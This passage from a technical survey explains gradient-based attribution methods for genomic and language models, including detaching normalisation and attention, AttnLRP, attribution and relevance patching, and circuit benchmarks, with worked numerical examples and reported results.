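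Researchers mostly have to use gradients on the largest models. Borzoi, published in 2025, predicts gene activity from about 524,000 letters, so full mutagenesis would take nearly 1.6 million forward passes for a single input. The supplement to the Borzoi paper, *Predicting RNA-seq coverage from DNA sequence*, calls this intractable for finding new motifs and uses gradient times input on 5,000 genes instead. In a window of 192 letters around the most important position, the gradient scores had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the scores from full mutagenesis. Gradient scores from two separately trained copies of Borzoi had a median correlation of 0.53, so the researchers averaged the gradients of four copies to reduce this variation.

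They still prefer full mutagenesis for studying a short region, where it takes far fewer passes. It also remains practical for models with short inputs. *Sequence–activity mapping and model-guided engineering of the phenol-responsive DmpR–Po σ54 promoter* tests all 468,000 single-letter changes to 1,000 sequences of 156 letters. *XChrom*, a model of DNA accessibility with inputs of 1,344 letters, also uses three forward passes per position, then centres the four scores to sum to zero.

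Full mutagenesis can miss important letters when other letters compensate for their loss. The Borzoi researchers found that, near the ends of genes, changing one letter at a time missed some of the signals that determine where an RNA molecule ends. A better gradient estimate of the effects of single mutations would not have helped, so they shuffled whole windows of letters instead.

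## Word attributions in language models: normalisation and attention break the linear reading

A language model also takes a sequence of symbols as input, but it represents each word as a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers instead of a single 1 among zeros. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which keep one vector for each position in the text. This vector starts as the word's own vector, and the model repeatedly adds information to it. Some of this information comes from attention layers, which take a weighted average of vectors from different positions. The weights are positive and add to 1, and the model recomputes them for every text. In most designs, a normalisation layer rescales the vector to a standard size before each step.

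A word's score is still the sum of gradient times input over the entries of its vector. Golden (2025) notes in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* that many open language models have no biases in their linear layers. Removing the biases was enough to make the scores add up to the output in the ReLU image classifiers, but it isn't enough in a transformer, because normalisation and attention layers multiply or divide one function of the input by another.

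### A layer that ignores scale

The Llama models use root-mean-square normalisation, which divides a vector by the typical size of its coordinates:

N(x) = x / r, where r = √((x_1² + … + x_n²) / n)

For the vector (3, 4), the mean of the squares is 12.5 and its square root, r, is 3.536, so dividing by r gives (0.849, 1.131). The vector (6, 8) gives the same result because r doubles too. The layer is therefore homogeneous of degree 0, and by Euler's theorem the scores through it sum to zero whatever the output is.

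Take the first coordinate, 0.849, as the output F. Its derivatives are

∂F/∂x_1 = 1/r − x_1²/(2r³) = 0.283 − 0.102 = 0.181

∂F/∂x_2 = −x_1·x_2/(2r³) = −0.136

Multiplying the gradients by the inputs, 3 and 4, gives scores of 0.543 and −0.543. The term 1/r is the direct effect of x_1, and the negative terms appear because raising either coordinate also raises r. If r is detached, meaning the backward pass treats it as a constant, only 1/r remains and the scores become 0.849 and 0, which add up to the output.

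| Method | Score of the 3 | Score of the 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.543 | −0.543 | 0 |
| Gradient times input with r detached | 0.849 | 0 | 0.849 |
| Occlusion | 0.849 | −0.566 | 0.283 |
| Integrated gradients | 4.494 | −3.645 | 0.849 |

Detaching gives the first coordinate exactly the right attribution but gives the second zero, although removing the 4 would raise the output to 1.414. Gradient times input is much closer for the second coordinate.

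Integrated gradients restores the total but makes both scores several times larger than the output. Real layers add a small constant under the square root to avoid dividing by zero, and the last row assumes a constant of 0.00001. A smaller constant would make the two scores even larger, because the gradient is very large near the zero baseline. So averaging over the path, which helped with the fireboat, does not fix the problem for this layer on its own.

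Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, prove the general result for LayerNorm, a similar layer that also subtracts the mean. The scores entering the layer add up to the scores leaving it, multiplied by

ε / (ε + variance)

where ε is the small constant. If ε is 0.00001 and the variance is 1, only about one part in 100,000 of the total survives.

The word scores in a whole transformer need not add up to zero, because the model adds each layer's output to the vector it already has. Suppose a model adds the output u of one block to the word vectors x and then normalises the sum. If the block also begins with a normalisation layer, scaling x leaves u unchanged. The scores for x and u at the final normalisation must cancel, so the words' scores add up to minus the block's contribution, and their total can have the wrong sign.

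### Attention uses each word twice

An attention layer computes a query, a key and a value from each word vector. The value holds the information that the word passes on. To compute the output at one position, the layer multiplies that position's query by each key to get matching scores, applies a softmax to turn the scores into weights, and averages the values with those weights. Changing a word therefore changes both its value and the weight that value gets.

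Suppose a third position attends to the words "superb film", and every key, value and query is a single number. "Superb" has a key of 1.099 and a value of 4, "film" has 0 for both, and the query is 1. The matching scores are 1.099 and 0, which the softmax turns into weights of 0.75 and 0.25. The output is 0.75 × 4 = 3.

Gradient times input gives the value of "superb" a score of 4 × 0.75 = 3. Its key also gets a score, because a larger key would attract more weight:

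1.099 × 0.75 × 0.25 × 4 = 0.824

The query gets another 0.824 for the same reason. The scores add up to 4.648. "Superb" alone scores 3.824, although removing it lowers the output by only 3.

Ali and colleagues show that, under a simplifying assumption about averages, the excess equals twice the covariance between the matching scores and the vectors that the layer averages. In the example, the excess is 2 × 0.824 = 1.648. The excess is negative when the layer attends most to words that lower the output, so some attention layers get too much credit and others too little.

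### Treating both factors as constants

Ali and colleagues propose detaching the attention weights and the normalising factor, then running ordinary gradient times input. For "superb film", the value gets 3, the key and query get 0, and the attributions sum to the output. This requires a few code changes and is usually slightly faster than the original, since the backward pass has less to differentiate. They derive the method as a form of LRP in which each layer passes on all of its relevance.

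They first compared the sum of the scores with the output on two trained transformers. With detaching, the sum was close to the output, and they attribute the remaining gap to biases. With plain gradient times input on a digit classifier, the sums were almost anticorrelated with the output, possibly for the same reason that the one-block model gets the wrong sign.

They then tested the ranking of the words in two ways. In the first test, they replaced every word with a placeholder and restored the words from the highest score to the lowest, recording the probability of the correct class. In the second, they removed words from the smallest absolute score upwards and recorded the squared change in the logits. The results for two collections of film reviews were:

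| Method | IMDB, restoring (higher is better) | SST-2, restoring (higher is better) | IMDB, removing (lower is better) | SST-2, removing (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.673 | 0.664 | 2.16 | 3.97 |
| Attention weights of the last layer | 0.708 | 0.712 | 1.65 | 2.56 |
| Gradient times input | 0.920 | 0.847 | 0.87 | 2.10 |
| Attention weights detached | 0.911 | 0.855 | 0.77 | 2.02 |
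| Normalisation detached | 0.935 | 0.907 | 0.69 | 1.78 |
| Both detached | 0.939 | 0.908 | 0.65 | 1.56 |

Detaching both the normalisation and the attention weights gave the best results in both tests on all nine datasets, which included tweets, molecules and digits. Most of the improvement came from detaching the normalisation. Detaching only the attention weights made the first test slightly worse on IMDB, so the case for detaching them is weaker. Plain gradient times input still did well because both tests depend on how the words are ranked by attribution, and that ranking can be roughly right even when the sum of the attributions is badly wrong.

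Ali and colleagues also used the method to look for bias in DistilBERT, a small language model, after it had been trained to classify film reviews. They estimated how much people's names contributed to the difference between the positive and negative outputs. They found no consistent difference between male and female names, but Western male names such as "lee", "barry" and "coen" pushed the output most strongly towards positive, while "chan", "castro" and "saddam hussein" were among the most negative. These results help identify cases to investigate, but they don't establish an ethnic bias, since the Coen brothers are well-known directors and the model may have learned which film-makers get good reviews.

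### What detaching hides

Detaching the attention weights hides why the layer attended to one word and not another. In the "superb film" example, the query gets a score of zero, even though setting it to 0 would give both words a weight of ½ and lower the output from 3 to 2. When a model answers a question about a long passage, the question largely determines which part of the passage the model attends to, but with the weights detached, the question's words get no credit for directing attention there.

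Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, developed a version of LRP that sends relevance through the attention weights as well. You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, set out its rules, which we can apply to the same example:

1. The output of 3 is a product of weights and values, so each side gets half, which is 1.5.
2. The softmax passes relevance from the weights back to the matching scores by ordinary gradient times input. The matching score of "superb" gets 1.099 × (1.5 − 0.75 × 1.5) = 0.412.
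3. That matching score is the product of a key and a query, which get 0.206 each.

The remaining 1.088 is lost at the softmax, which behaves partly like a bias because it gives equal weights even when every matching score is zero.

| Method | "Superb" | Query | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 3.824 | 0.824 | 4.648 |
| Attention weights detached | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| AttnLRP | 1.706 | 0.206 | 1.912 |
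| Occlusion | 3 | 1 | 4 |

AttnLRP assigns some credit to the query, but in this example its score for "superb" is further from the occlusion score than either of the other methods' scores. It is still closely related to gradient times input. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) applies AttnLRP to forecasting models and computes it in a single backward pass, as the input times a gradient with modified local rules.

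Achtibat and colleagues report that AttnLRP is more faithful than the alternatives on LLaMa 2, Mixtral 8x7b, Flan-T5 and vision transformers. A study by You and colleagues found that the result depends on the test. They fine-tuned BERT, an earlier language model, on film reviews and compared AttnLRP with a version of LRP that detaches the attention weights. AttnLRP did better on tests that insert or delete words in order of their scores, but the detached version correlated better with the effect of leaving out one word at a time. Detaching helped most in the middle and late layers, while AttnLRP's rule could be better in the early ones.

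They suggest two reasons why propagating attributions through the softmax can make them worse. When all the matching scores are equal, the softmax spreads its weight evenly, and LRP credits the words for this even though they did not cause it. When the matching scores are large but similar, the gradient describes only the effect of tiny changes and misses the large effect of removing a word.

Splitting products in half also makes the scores depend on the order in which the program multiplies. You et al. use the example of x_1·x_2·x_3 at (2, 3, 4), where the output is 24. Multiplying the first two numbers first gives scores of 6, 6 and 12, while multiplying the last two first gives 12, 6 and 6. Gradient times input gives each feature 24 in either case, which matches occlusion exactly, although the scores add up to three times the output. You et al. found the same dependence in a small attention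 network for handwritten digits, without a softmax, where two equivalent orders of multiplication gave different maps.

The better approach seems to depend on the question. Detaching the attention weights is suited to finding which words supplied the content of a prediction, given where the model attended. Finding out why it attended there requires the gradient through those weights or, better, an experiment that changes the words.

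### A whole language model as one matrix

Golden extends detaching to every nonlinear part of a language model. In addition to the attention weights and the normalising factors, he detaches part of each activation function. Many language models use Swish, which multiplies its input by a sigmoid:

Swish(z) = z · sigmoid(z)

With the sigmoid detached, the derivative is sigmoid(z), which equals Swish(z)/z, the ratio LRP uses in place of the derivative. The Llama models multiply a Swish by a linear function of the same input, and there Golden detaches the whole Swish and keeps the linear part.

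Every layer then multiplies its input by a matrix that stays fixed in the backward pass, so the whole model becomes a sum of matrices times word vectors:

y = J_1·x_1 + … + J_k·x_k

Here x_i is the vector of word i, y is the vector from which the model predicts the next word, and J_i is a matrix of detached derivatives. In Llama 3.2 3B, each J_i is 3,072 × 3,072. Choosing one predicted word and multiplying out the terms gives a detached gradient times input score for each word in the prompt.

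Golden tested the formula on the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the" with models from the Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families. The standard deviation of the error was about a millionth of the output's in 32-bit arithmetic and about a thousandth in 16-bit. The ordinary gradient did not reproduce the output. He reports that the method also works on other model families and on a compressed Llama model with 70 billion parameters.

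This accuracy confirms that the code is correct, but it is weak evidence that the matrices explain the model. Many other matrices reproduce the output just as well. For a single word vector x with output y, the matrix with entries y_i·x_j/(x·x) turns x into y exactly, and computing it requires only x and y. The choice of what to detach also changes the scores. For the product x_1·x_2 at (2, 5), detaching the first factor gives the scores 0 and 10 and detaching the second gives 10 and 0, although both pairs add up to the output.

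The phrase "locally linear" also needs care, because Golden's matrices reproduce the output only at the exact input for which he computed them, whereas a ReLU network's linear function holds throughout a region. The ordinary gradient better predicts the effect of small changes to the input, while the detached gradient divides the existing output among the inputs.

The matrices may still contain useful information about the model. Golden found that a few directions account for most of what each matrix does. When he translated the main directions for the bridge prompt into words, the input words included "bridge" and "Marin", and the output words included "most", which Llama 3.2 3B predicted next.

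### B-cos networks

The B-cos networks that Rao and colleagues trained on photographs also compute their output as an input-dependent matrix times the input, but by design. Each unit replaces the usual weighted sum with

|cos(x, w)|^(B−1) · (w·x)

where w has length 1 and cos(x, w) measures how closely the input and the weights point in the same direction. If B is 1, this is an ordinary linear unit without a bias. If B is larger, the unit responds strongly only when its weights align with the input.

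With B = 2 and the input (3, 4) again, a unit with weights (0.6, 0.8) points in the same direction as the input and outputs 5. A unit with weights (1, 0) has a cosine of 0.6 with the input, so it outputs 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 instead of 3. To get large outputs, training has to turn the weights towards the patterns in the data. *Holistically Explainable Vision Transformers* and similar work rely on this alignment to make the maps readable.

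For the second unit, the input-dependent weights are (0.6, 0) and the scores are 1.8 and 0. These are also detached scores, because they treat the cosine as a constant. Ordinary gradient times input gives 2.952 and −1.152, which also add up to 1.8 because the unit is homogeneous of degree 1. Removing the 4 raises the output by 1.2, and only the ordinary scores reflect this. Building the matrix into the network therefore doesn't avoid the choice between detached and ordinary scores.

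Designers of B-cos networks cite advantages beyond exactness. *Holistically Explainable Vision Transformers* (2023) points out that gradient times input summarises a piecewise-linear network just as exactly, but that its maps are noisy and hard to interpret. *B-cos GNNs* (2026), which applies the design to graph neural networks, likewise says that the weights of a ReLU network at a given input need not align with that input.

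*B-cos LM* (2025) applies the design to language by converting pretrained models. It cites earlier work in which converted models gave explanations as good as those from models trained from scratch, with much less training. As with removing biases, the scores explain the converted model, not the original.

### Tests on current language models

Recent comparisons on decoder-only models, which write text one word at a time, mostly use plain gradient times input. In addition to their test with random blanking, Huang and Chan ran two tests that follow the ranking strictly. They removed words from the highest score to the lowest, 5% at a time, and measured how often the predicted label changed. They also started without the words and restored them in the same order. The averages over two sets of film reviews and BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about passages, were:

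| Test and model | Gradient times input | Attention | Integrated gradients | Value Zeroing | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing, Llama-3.1-8B (higher is better) | 0.265 | 0.276 | 0.245 | 0.286 | 0.231 |
| Removing, Mistral-7B (higher is better) | 0.260 | 0.302 | 0.252 | 0.283 | 0.238 |
| Restoring, Llama-3.1-8B (lower is better) | 0.144 | 0.152 | 0.153 | 0.150 | 0.213 |
| Restoring, Mistral-7B (lower is better) | 0.142 | 0.143 | 0.152 | 0.162 | 0.224 |

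Gradient times input beats integrated gradients in every row. It does worse than attention and Value Zeroing (a relative of occlusion) when words are removed, but better than both when words are restored, though it only barely beats attention on Mistral.

The averages also hide a large difference between tasks. When words were removed in the Llama tests, gradient times input scored 0.193 on IMDb reviews, not far above the 0.177 for random scores, while attention scored 0.257. On BoolQ the order reversed, with gradient times input at 0.296 and attention at 0.239. The same reversal occurred with Mistral. An overall average is a poor basis for choosing between the two methods.

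Huang and Chan also repeated their random-blanking test with the attention weights frozen at their original values. This measures what the words contribute as content, which detached scores also describe. On Llama, gradient times input averaged 0.582 when the test kept high-scoring words and 0.523 when it removed them, compared with 0.569 and 0.516 for attention. They did not test AttnLRP or the repair by Ali and colleagues, so these results do not show whether detaching would help on such models.

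Their own method, Grad-ELLM, does something similar within each attention layer. It multiplies the values by the gradient at the layer's output and by a weight for each word. Grad-ELLM had the best average on both smaller models when the random-blanking test removed high-scoring words. However, they used the results to choose how many layers to include for each dataset and model, which gives Grad-ELLM an advantage over methods with default settings.

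How a test removes words also matters. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) compared attention with a method they call "gradient" on seven language models with up to 8 billion parameters. They kept the top-scoring fifth of the words and measured how often these preserved the prediction better than 50 random selections of the same size. They either deleted the remaining words or replaced them with words from other examples.

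On e-SNLI, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, attention on Llama 3.2 beat 86.4% of the random selections when the test deleted words, but only 42.6% when it replaced them. The gradient method's result barely changed, from 83.7% to 83.4%. With deletion, the gradient method did worse than random in 14 of 28 combinations of model and dataset, and attention did in 4. In some of these cases, the gradient method gave the highest scores to words such as "a" at the start of a sentence. These results bear on gradient times input only indirectly, but they show that a high raw score means little without a random control.

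### Answers longer than one word

To attribute a longer answer, people often compute a set of scores for each generated word and add them up. This ignores how each generated word depends on the ones before it. Suppose a model solves an arithmetic problem by first writing an intermediate result and then using it to write the answer. The answer depends mostly on the intermediate result, so the numbers in the question may get very little direct credit.

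Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, pass credit back through the earlier words. For each generated word or sentence, they set negative scores to zero and rescale the rest to add up to 1. If the answer gets 80% of its credit from an intermediate result, and that result gets all of its credit from one sentence in the question, that sentence receives the 80%. The method works with any attribution scores, but setting negative scores to zero removes all evidence that a word counted against the output.

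They tested it on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models, using integrated gradients, occlusion of whole sentences and three other methods. Passing the credit back improved every result on their deletion tests. On maths problems with irrelevant sentences mixed in, it also usually spread the credit more evenly over the relevant ones. On Llama 3 8B, the share of relevant sentences that got roughly their fair portion rose from 26% to 44% for occlusion but fell from 16% to 15% for integrated gradients.

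Whether integrated gradients or occlusion does better again depends on the measure. Without passing credit back, integrated gradients covered the relevant sentences better on three of the four models. But occlusion did better on the deletion tests with longer documents, scoring 0.341 on Llama 3 8B against 0.474 for integrated gradients (lower is better). Those tests favour occlusion because they replace sentences with the same end-of-text marker that occlusion uses.

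## Internal components of a language model: many effects estimated from one backward pass

Word attributions show which parts of a prompt influenced a language model's output, but not which parts of the model produced it. Each attention layer in a transformer consists of several heads, each with its own queries, keys and values. Between the attention layers are MLP layers, small networks that process each position separately. Both kinds of layer add their results to the residual stream, the vector that the model keeps for each position. Researchers can find which heads or neurons produce a behaviour by measuring the effect of each one, but this takes many runs. Multiplying a gradient by a difference estimates all the effects at once.

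### Copying an activation from one run into another

The direct measurement is activation patching. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, explains it with two prompts that differ in one name:

- Clean: "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to"
- Corrupted: "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave the bag to"

The right continuation is "Mary" for the first prompt and "John" for the second. To measure the model's preference, Nanda subtracts the logit for "John" from the logit for "Mary". The procedure has three steps:

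1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its internal activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the logit difference.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but replace one activation with its saved value from the clean run, and record how far the logit difference moves.

In GPT-2 Small, an early language model with 12 layers, copying the residual stream in the early layers restores the clean answer when it is done at the name that differs, the one just before "gave". After layers 7 and 8, copying it at the last word restores the answer instead, so the information about which name was repeated must move to the end of the sentence around those layers. Parts of the model that detect English text, or that predict a name will come next, behave much the same in both runs, so patching them changes little.

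The direction of copying affects which heads the test finds. Suppose two heads each carry the answer and either is enough. Copying one head's output from the clean run into the corrupted run restores the answer, so this test finds both heads. Copying one head's output from the corrupted run into the clean run leaves the answer unchanged, because the other head still works, so the reverse test finds neither.

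The other run serves as the baseline. Unlike a black image or a zero vector, it supplies values that the model produces on some text. But researchers still have to choose which run to use, and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes that replacing activations with zeros, averages or values from another prompt may identify different parts of the model for the same task.

### Estimating every patch at once

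Write a for a component's activation in the run that receives the patch, a′ for its activation in the other run, and M for the output measure. A first-order Taylor expansion around a gives

M(a′) − M(a) ≈ (a′ − a) · ∇M(a)

Nanda calls this estimate attribution patching. If a′ is zero, the right side is the negative of the gradient times input score, with the activation in place of the input. The signs are opposite because patching measures the change from replacing the activation, while attribution measures the activation's contribution.

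A head's activation is a list of numbers, so its score is the sum of each number times its gradient. The scores of all the heads in one layer add up to the layer's score. Scores from different layers should not be added, since a later head's activation already reflects what the earlier heads did.

The method needs one forward pass for each of the two prompts and one backward pass, whatever the number of components. Nanda compares this with activation patching on GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers of 25 heads. With a prompt of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words), patching each head at each position takes 48 × 25 × 100 = 120,000 forward passes. A backward pass takes about as much computation as two forward passes, so attribution patching takes the equivalent of four forward passes, about 30,000 times less computation. The difference is far larger for single neurons. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and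 colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters.

The output measure needs a nonzero gradient on the unpatched run. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) point out in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* that this rules out KL divergence, a common measure of how far the patched model's predictions are from the original ones. KL divergence is zero when nothing has changed and can never be negative, so the unpatched run is at a minimum, where the gradient is zero and every component scores zero. The logit difference avoids this problem. It also suits a linear estimate because, according to the guide *How to use and interpret activation patching*, most patching effects are linear and additive in the logits.

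### How well the estimates match

Nanda compared the two methods on GPT-2 Small. The estimates were good for the outputs of heads and for their queries, keys, values and attention weights, but poor for the whole residual stream and the first MLP layer. A linear estimate works best for small changes, but copying the whole residual stream replaces everything the model has computed at that position. The first MLP layer seems to act as an extension of the word vectors, and Nanda suggests that a linear estimate is inaccurate for a change from one word to another.

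Nanda therefore recommends using attribution patching for exploration and checking the highest scores with ordinary patching. One extra run is enough to rule out an unimportant head that scored high, but an important head that scored low is a more serious problem because nobody will check it.

Syed and colleagues applied the estimate to connections between components, a method they call edge attribution patching. They keep the highest-scoring connections as a circuit, a part of the network that performs the task. They compared their circuits with ones that researchers had worked out by hand for three tasks. On two of them, their method recovered the known circuit better than ACDC, an automated method that removes connections one at a time, using activation patching to choose which.

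The estimates were not very accurate. On a task about Python documentation, they explained only 27% of the variation in the true patching effects and were typically about twice as large as those effects. When Syed and colleagues moved one badly overestimated activation gradually from its clean to its corrupted value, the output changed fastest at the start and then began to level off, so the estimate based on the initial slope was too large.

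A rough estimate can still be good enough to select a circuit, because selection depends only on how the connections rank. Syed and colleagues acknowledge that the circuits used as the reference for comparison were found by hand and are imperfect. Running ACDC on the connections kept by the first selection improved the results further, which supports using the estimate as a filter.

### Saturated attention and cancelling effects

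Kramár and colleagues identified two reasons why attribution patching can miss important components. One is saturation in an attention head, the same problem that hid the fireboat.

Suppose a head attends to two words with values of 4 and 0 and matching scores of 6 and 0. The softmax gives the first word a weight of 0.9975, so the head outputs 3.99. In the other run, the first word's key gives a matching score of 0. Copying that key into this run lowers the weight to 0.5 and the output to 2, a fall of 1.99. But the softmax is almost flat at a score of 6, where the output changes by 0.0099 per unit of score. Attribution patching therefore predicts a fall of 6 × 0.0099 = 0.059, about 3% of the true effect.

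The fix is to compute the new attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for the steps after them. In this example, the weight falls by 0.4975 and the output's derivative with respect to it is 4, which gives the correct fall of 1.99 in the output. Doing this for every query and key takes less computation than two forward passes.

The other cause is cancellation. A component can affect the output both directly and indirectly through later layers, and these effects can have opposite signs. If the direct effect is 10 and the indirect effect is −9, the total is 1. A 10% error in the indirect effect changes it to −9.9 and the total to 0.1, so a component that matters seems almost irrelevant.

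Kramár and colleagues propose GradDrop for this problem. It repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the scores. In a six-layer model where the whole indirect effect passes through one later layer, blocking that layer gives a score of 10. Blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and blocking any one of the other four gives 0.1. GradDrop divides the total by one less than the number of layers, so the score is 10.4 / 5 = 2.08. This is twice the true effect, but the component no longer looks irrelevant.

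They call the combination of both corrections AtP* and tested it on Pythia language models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They measured the total number of forward passes needed to find the most important components and confirm them by ordinary patching. Plain attribution patching beat every alternative they tried, including patching random groups of components, and the corrections improved it further. They show the size of these gains mainly in plots. The attention correction accounted for most of the improvement in the attention example they analyse, while GradDrop recovered a few neurons with large effects.

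GradDrop is less useful when researchers average over many prompt pairs, because the cancellation usually depends on the particular pair. Kramár and colleagues then recommend only the attention correction for heads and the plain method for neurons. They also propose patching random groups of low-scoring components to put a statistical limit on the largest effect still missing. They tested whether the method ranks components correctly, but not whether the estimated effect sizes are accurate.

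### Curvature in the rest of the network

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, try to predict which estimates will be wrong. They use the next term of the Taylor expansion:

M(a′) − M(a) ≈ (a′ − a) · ∇M(a) + ½ (a′ − a)ᵀ H (a′ − a)

H is the matrix of second derivatives of the output with respect to the component's activation. A second backward pass computes the product of H and the difference a′ − a without building the whole matrix. Dividing the size of the second-order term by the size of the first-order estimate gives a reliability score. If the score is close to 1 or higher, the estimate could be wrong by as much as its own value. Researchers can then correct only the estimates for components with high scores.

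Zhang and Wang found that most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds, not from the nonlinearity at the patched component. Across three model families, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the component's activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Using only the component's own curvature made the estimates worse, with errors above 750%. This is consistent with the finding about saturated attention, because a key or a query feeds straight into a softmax, whereas much of a neuron's path to the output is linear.

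For large changes, they divide the distance into several steps and apply the second-order formula at each. The attention head shows why this can be necessary:

| Method | Estimated change in the head's output |
|---|---|
| Attribution patching | −0.06 |
| One second-order step | −0.24 |
| Five second-order steps | −1.95 |
| Attention weights recomputed | −1.99 |
| Activation patching | −1.99 |

A single step hardly helps because the curvature is also small on the flat part of the softmax. But the reliability score is about 3, so it would flag the head for correction.

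On Llama-3.1-8B, five steps reduced the error by up to 82%. At this scale, Zhang and Wang estimate that integrated gradients would take about 25 days per task on one graphics processor. On smaller models, their method was more accurate than integrated gradients in the hardest setting and used less than a third of the computation. Applying it to every component is still much slower than attribution patching, so the reliability score matters as much as the correction.

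*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) instead changes the backward pass by using a softmax temperature of 2. The higher temperature makes the attention weights less extreme, which increases the gradient through a saturated head.

### Relevance patching

The residual stream needs a different remedy, detaching the normalising factor so that the gradient treats it as a constant, because normalisation causes much of the error. Copying a vector from a similar prompt usually changes its direction more than its length. For example, (3, 4) and (5, 0) have the same length, so root-mean-square normalisation divides both by 3.536. Replacing (3, 4) with (5, 0) therefore raises the first normalised coordinate by 2 / 3.536 = 0.566. The ordinary gradient predicts a rise of 0.905, because it estimates separately how the rise from 3 to 5 and the fall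 from 4 to 0 affect the length, and these estimates do not cancel as they should. With the normalising factor detached, the prediction is exactly 0.566.

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) introduces relevance patching, which keeps the difference a′ − a but replaces the gradient with coefficients from LRP. It does this by detaching the normalising factor and part of each activation function, much as Ali and colleagues and Golden do for words. In models that multiply two parts of an MLP layer, each part gets half the credit. Relevance patching still takes two forward passes and one backward pass.

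They tested it on 100 pairs of sentences like the one about John and Mary, and measured the correlation with the true patching effects. In each cell, the first number is for attribution patching and the second for relevance patching:

| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.75 → 0.97 | 0.98 → 0.96 | 0.20 → 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.74 → 0.85 | 0.46 → 0.97 | 0.01 → 0.96 |
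| Gemma2-2B | 0.39 → 0.77 | 0.94 → 0.96 | 0.91 → 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 → 0.55 | 0.40 → 0.57 | 0.47 → 0.62 |

Relevance patching did better than the plain estimate in 23 of the 24 comparisons across eight models. The exception was the attention outputs of GPT-2 Small, where the plain estimate was already very good. But on Qwen2-7B, the largest model, even the best correlation was 0.62, which leaves more than 60% of the variation in the true effects unexplained. All these results come from a single task with a fixed sentence pattern, so they may not hold for ordinary text.

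### Testing circuits on a benchmark

A good match for each component separately does not guarantee a good circuit. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, test the circuits themselves. MIB, short for Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, keeps the connections that a method ranks highest and replaces the activations on all the others with values from a second prompt. It then measures how much of the model's original behaviour remains:

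faithfulness = (M(circuit) − M(nothing kept)) / (M(whole model) − M(nothing kept))

A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit reproduces the whole model's logit difference. One of the benchmark's two main scores averages the distance from 1 over circuits of many sizes, so lower is better. The table compares activation patching with two versions of edge attribution patching, one using a single gradient and the other using integrated gradients with five steps. A dash means the method was too slow to run.

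| Task and model | Random | Activation patching | One gradient | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names, GPT-2 Small | 0.75 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Names, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.72 | 0.49 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Names, Llama-3.1 8B | 0.74 | – | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.73 | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Multiple choice, Llama-3.1 8B | 0.74 | – | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Hard science questions, Llama-3.1 8B | 0.74 | – | 0.18 | 0.22 |

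Mueller and colleagues conclude that this version of integrated gradients performs best on average, but its advantage over a single gradient is small. Across the eleven combinations of task and model, it scored better on four, worse on three and the same on four. Its average score was 0.068, compared with 0.075 for the single gradient (lower is better), and without the names task on Qwen the single gradient would be slightly ahead. Integrated gradients helped more consistently when the methods scored whole components instead of connections, improving the results in ten of the eleven cases.

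More surprisingly, exact activation patching did much worse than its approximation on Qwen. Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples because it is slow, which may explain part of the gap. They also point out that it measures each connection separately, while testing a circuit removes many at once. The same problem arose with the product x_1·x_2.

Attribution patching does not work on every task. *Failure by Interference* (2025) studies the mistakes that language models make when they balance parentheses. Edge attribution patching did not produce reasonably faithful circuits in that study, so the researchers went back to activation patching. Methods that learn which components to keep can also do better than attribution patching. *Matryoshka attribution*, which trains its scores, reports first place on the benchmark's public leaderboard for circuits made of connections.

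### Attribution graphs

All of these corrections are meant to bring a linear estimate closer to a nonlinear model. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, took the opposite approach with attribution graphs. They built a replacement model in which the direct effects between components are linear, so the product of activation and gradient gives those effects exactly.

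They first train a new component to imitate the MLP layers. It represents each layer's output as a combination of learned features, only a few of which are active at once. These are internal units, not numbers in the input, and researchers try to give each one a meaning from the texts that activate it. For a given prompt, they then make three further changes:

1. They freeze the attention weights at the values from the original model.
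2. They freeze the normalising factors in the same way.
3. They add the difference between each MLP layer's true output and its imitation as a fixed error term.

Any route from one learned feature to another that does not pass through a third now consists only of additions and multiplications by fixed numbers. The sum that enters feature t is therefore

z_t = constant + sum of a_s · w_st over all sources s

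Here a_s is the activation of a source s, and w_st is the total weight of the direct routes from s to t. The sources include earlier learned features, the word vectors and the error terms. Since w_st is the derivative of z_t with respect to a_s when the nonlinear parts are detached, each term is gradient times input. These terms appear as arrows in the graph.

For example, suppose z_t is the sum of 3 from one feature, −0.5 from another, 0.4 from an error term and a constant of −0.9, which equals 2. Removing the first feature's direct contribution lowers z_t by exactly 3, to −1. But if the target applies a ReLU, its activation falls by only 2, from 2 to 0. The contribution is exact only for the sum before the nonlinearity, not for the target's activation or the model's output several steps later.

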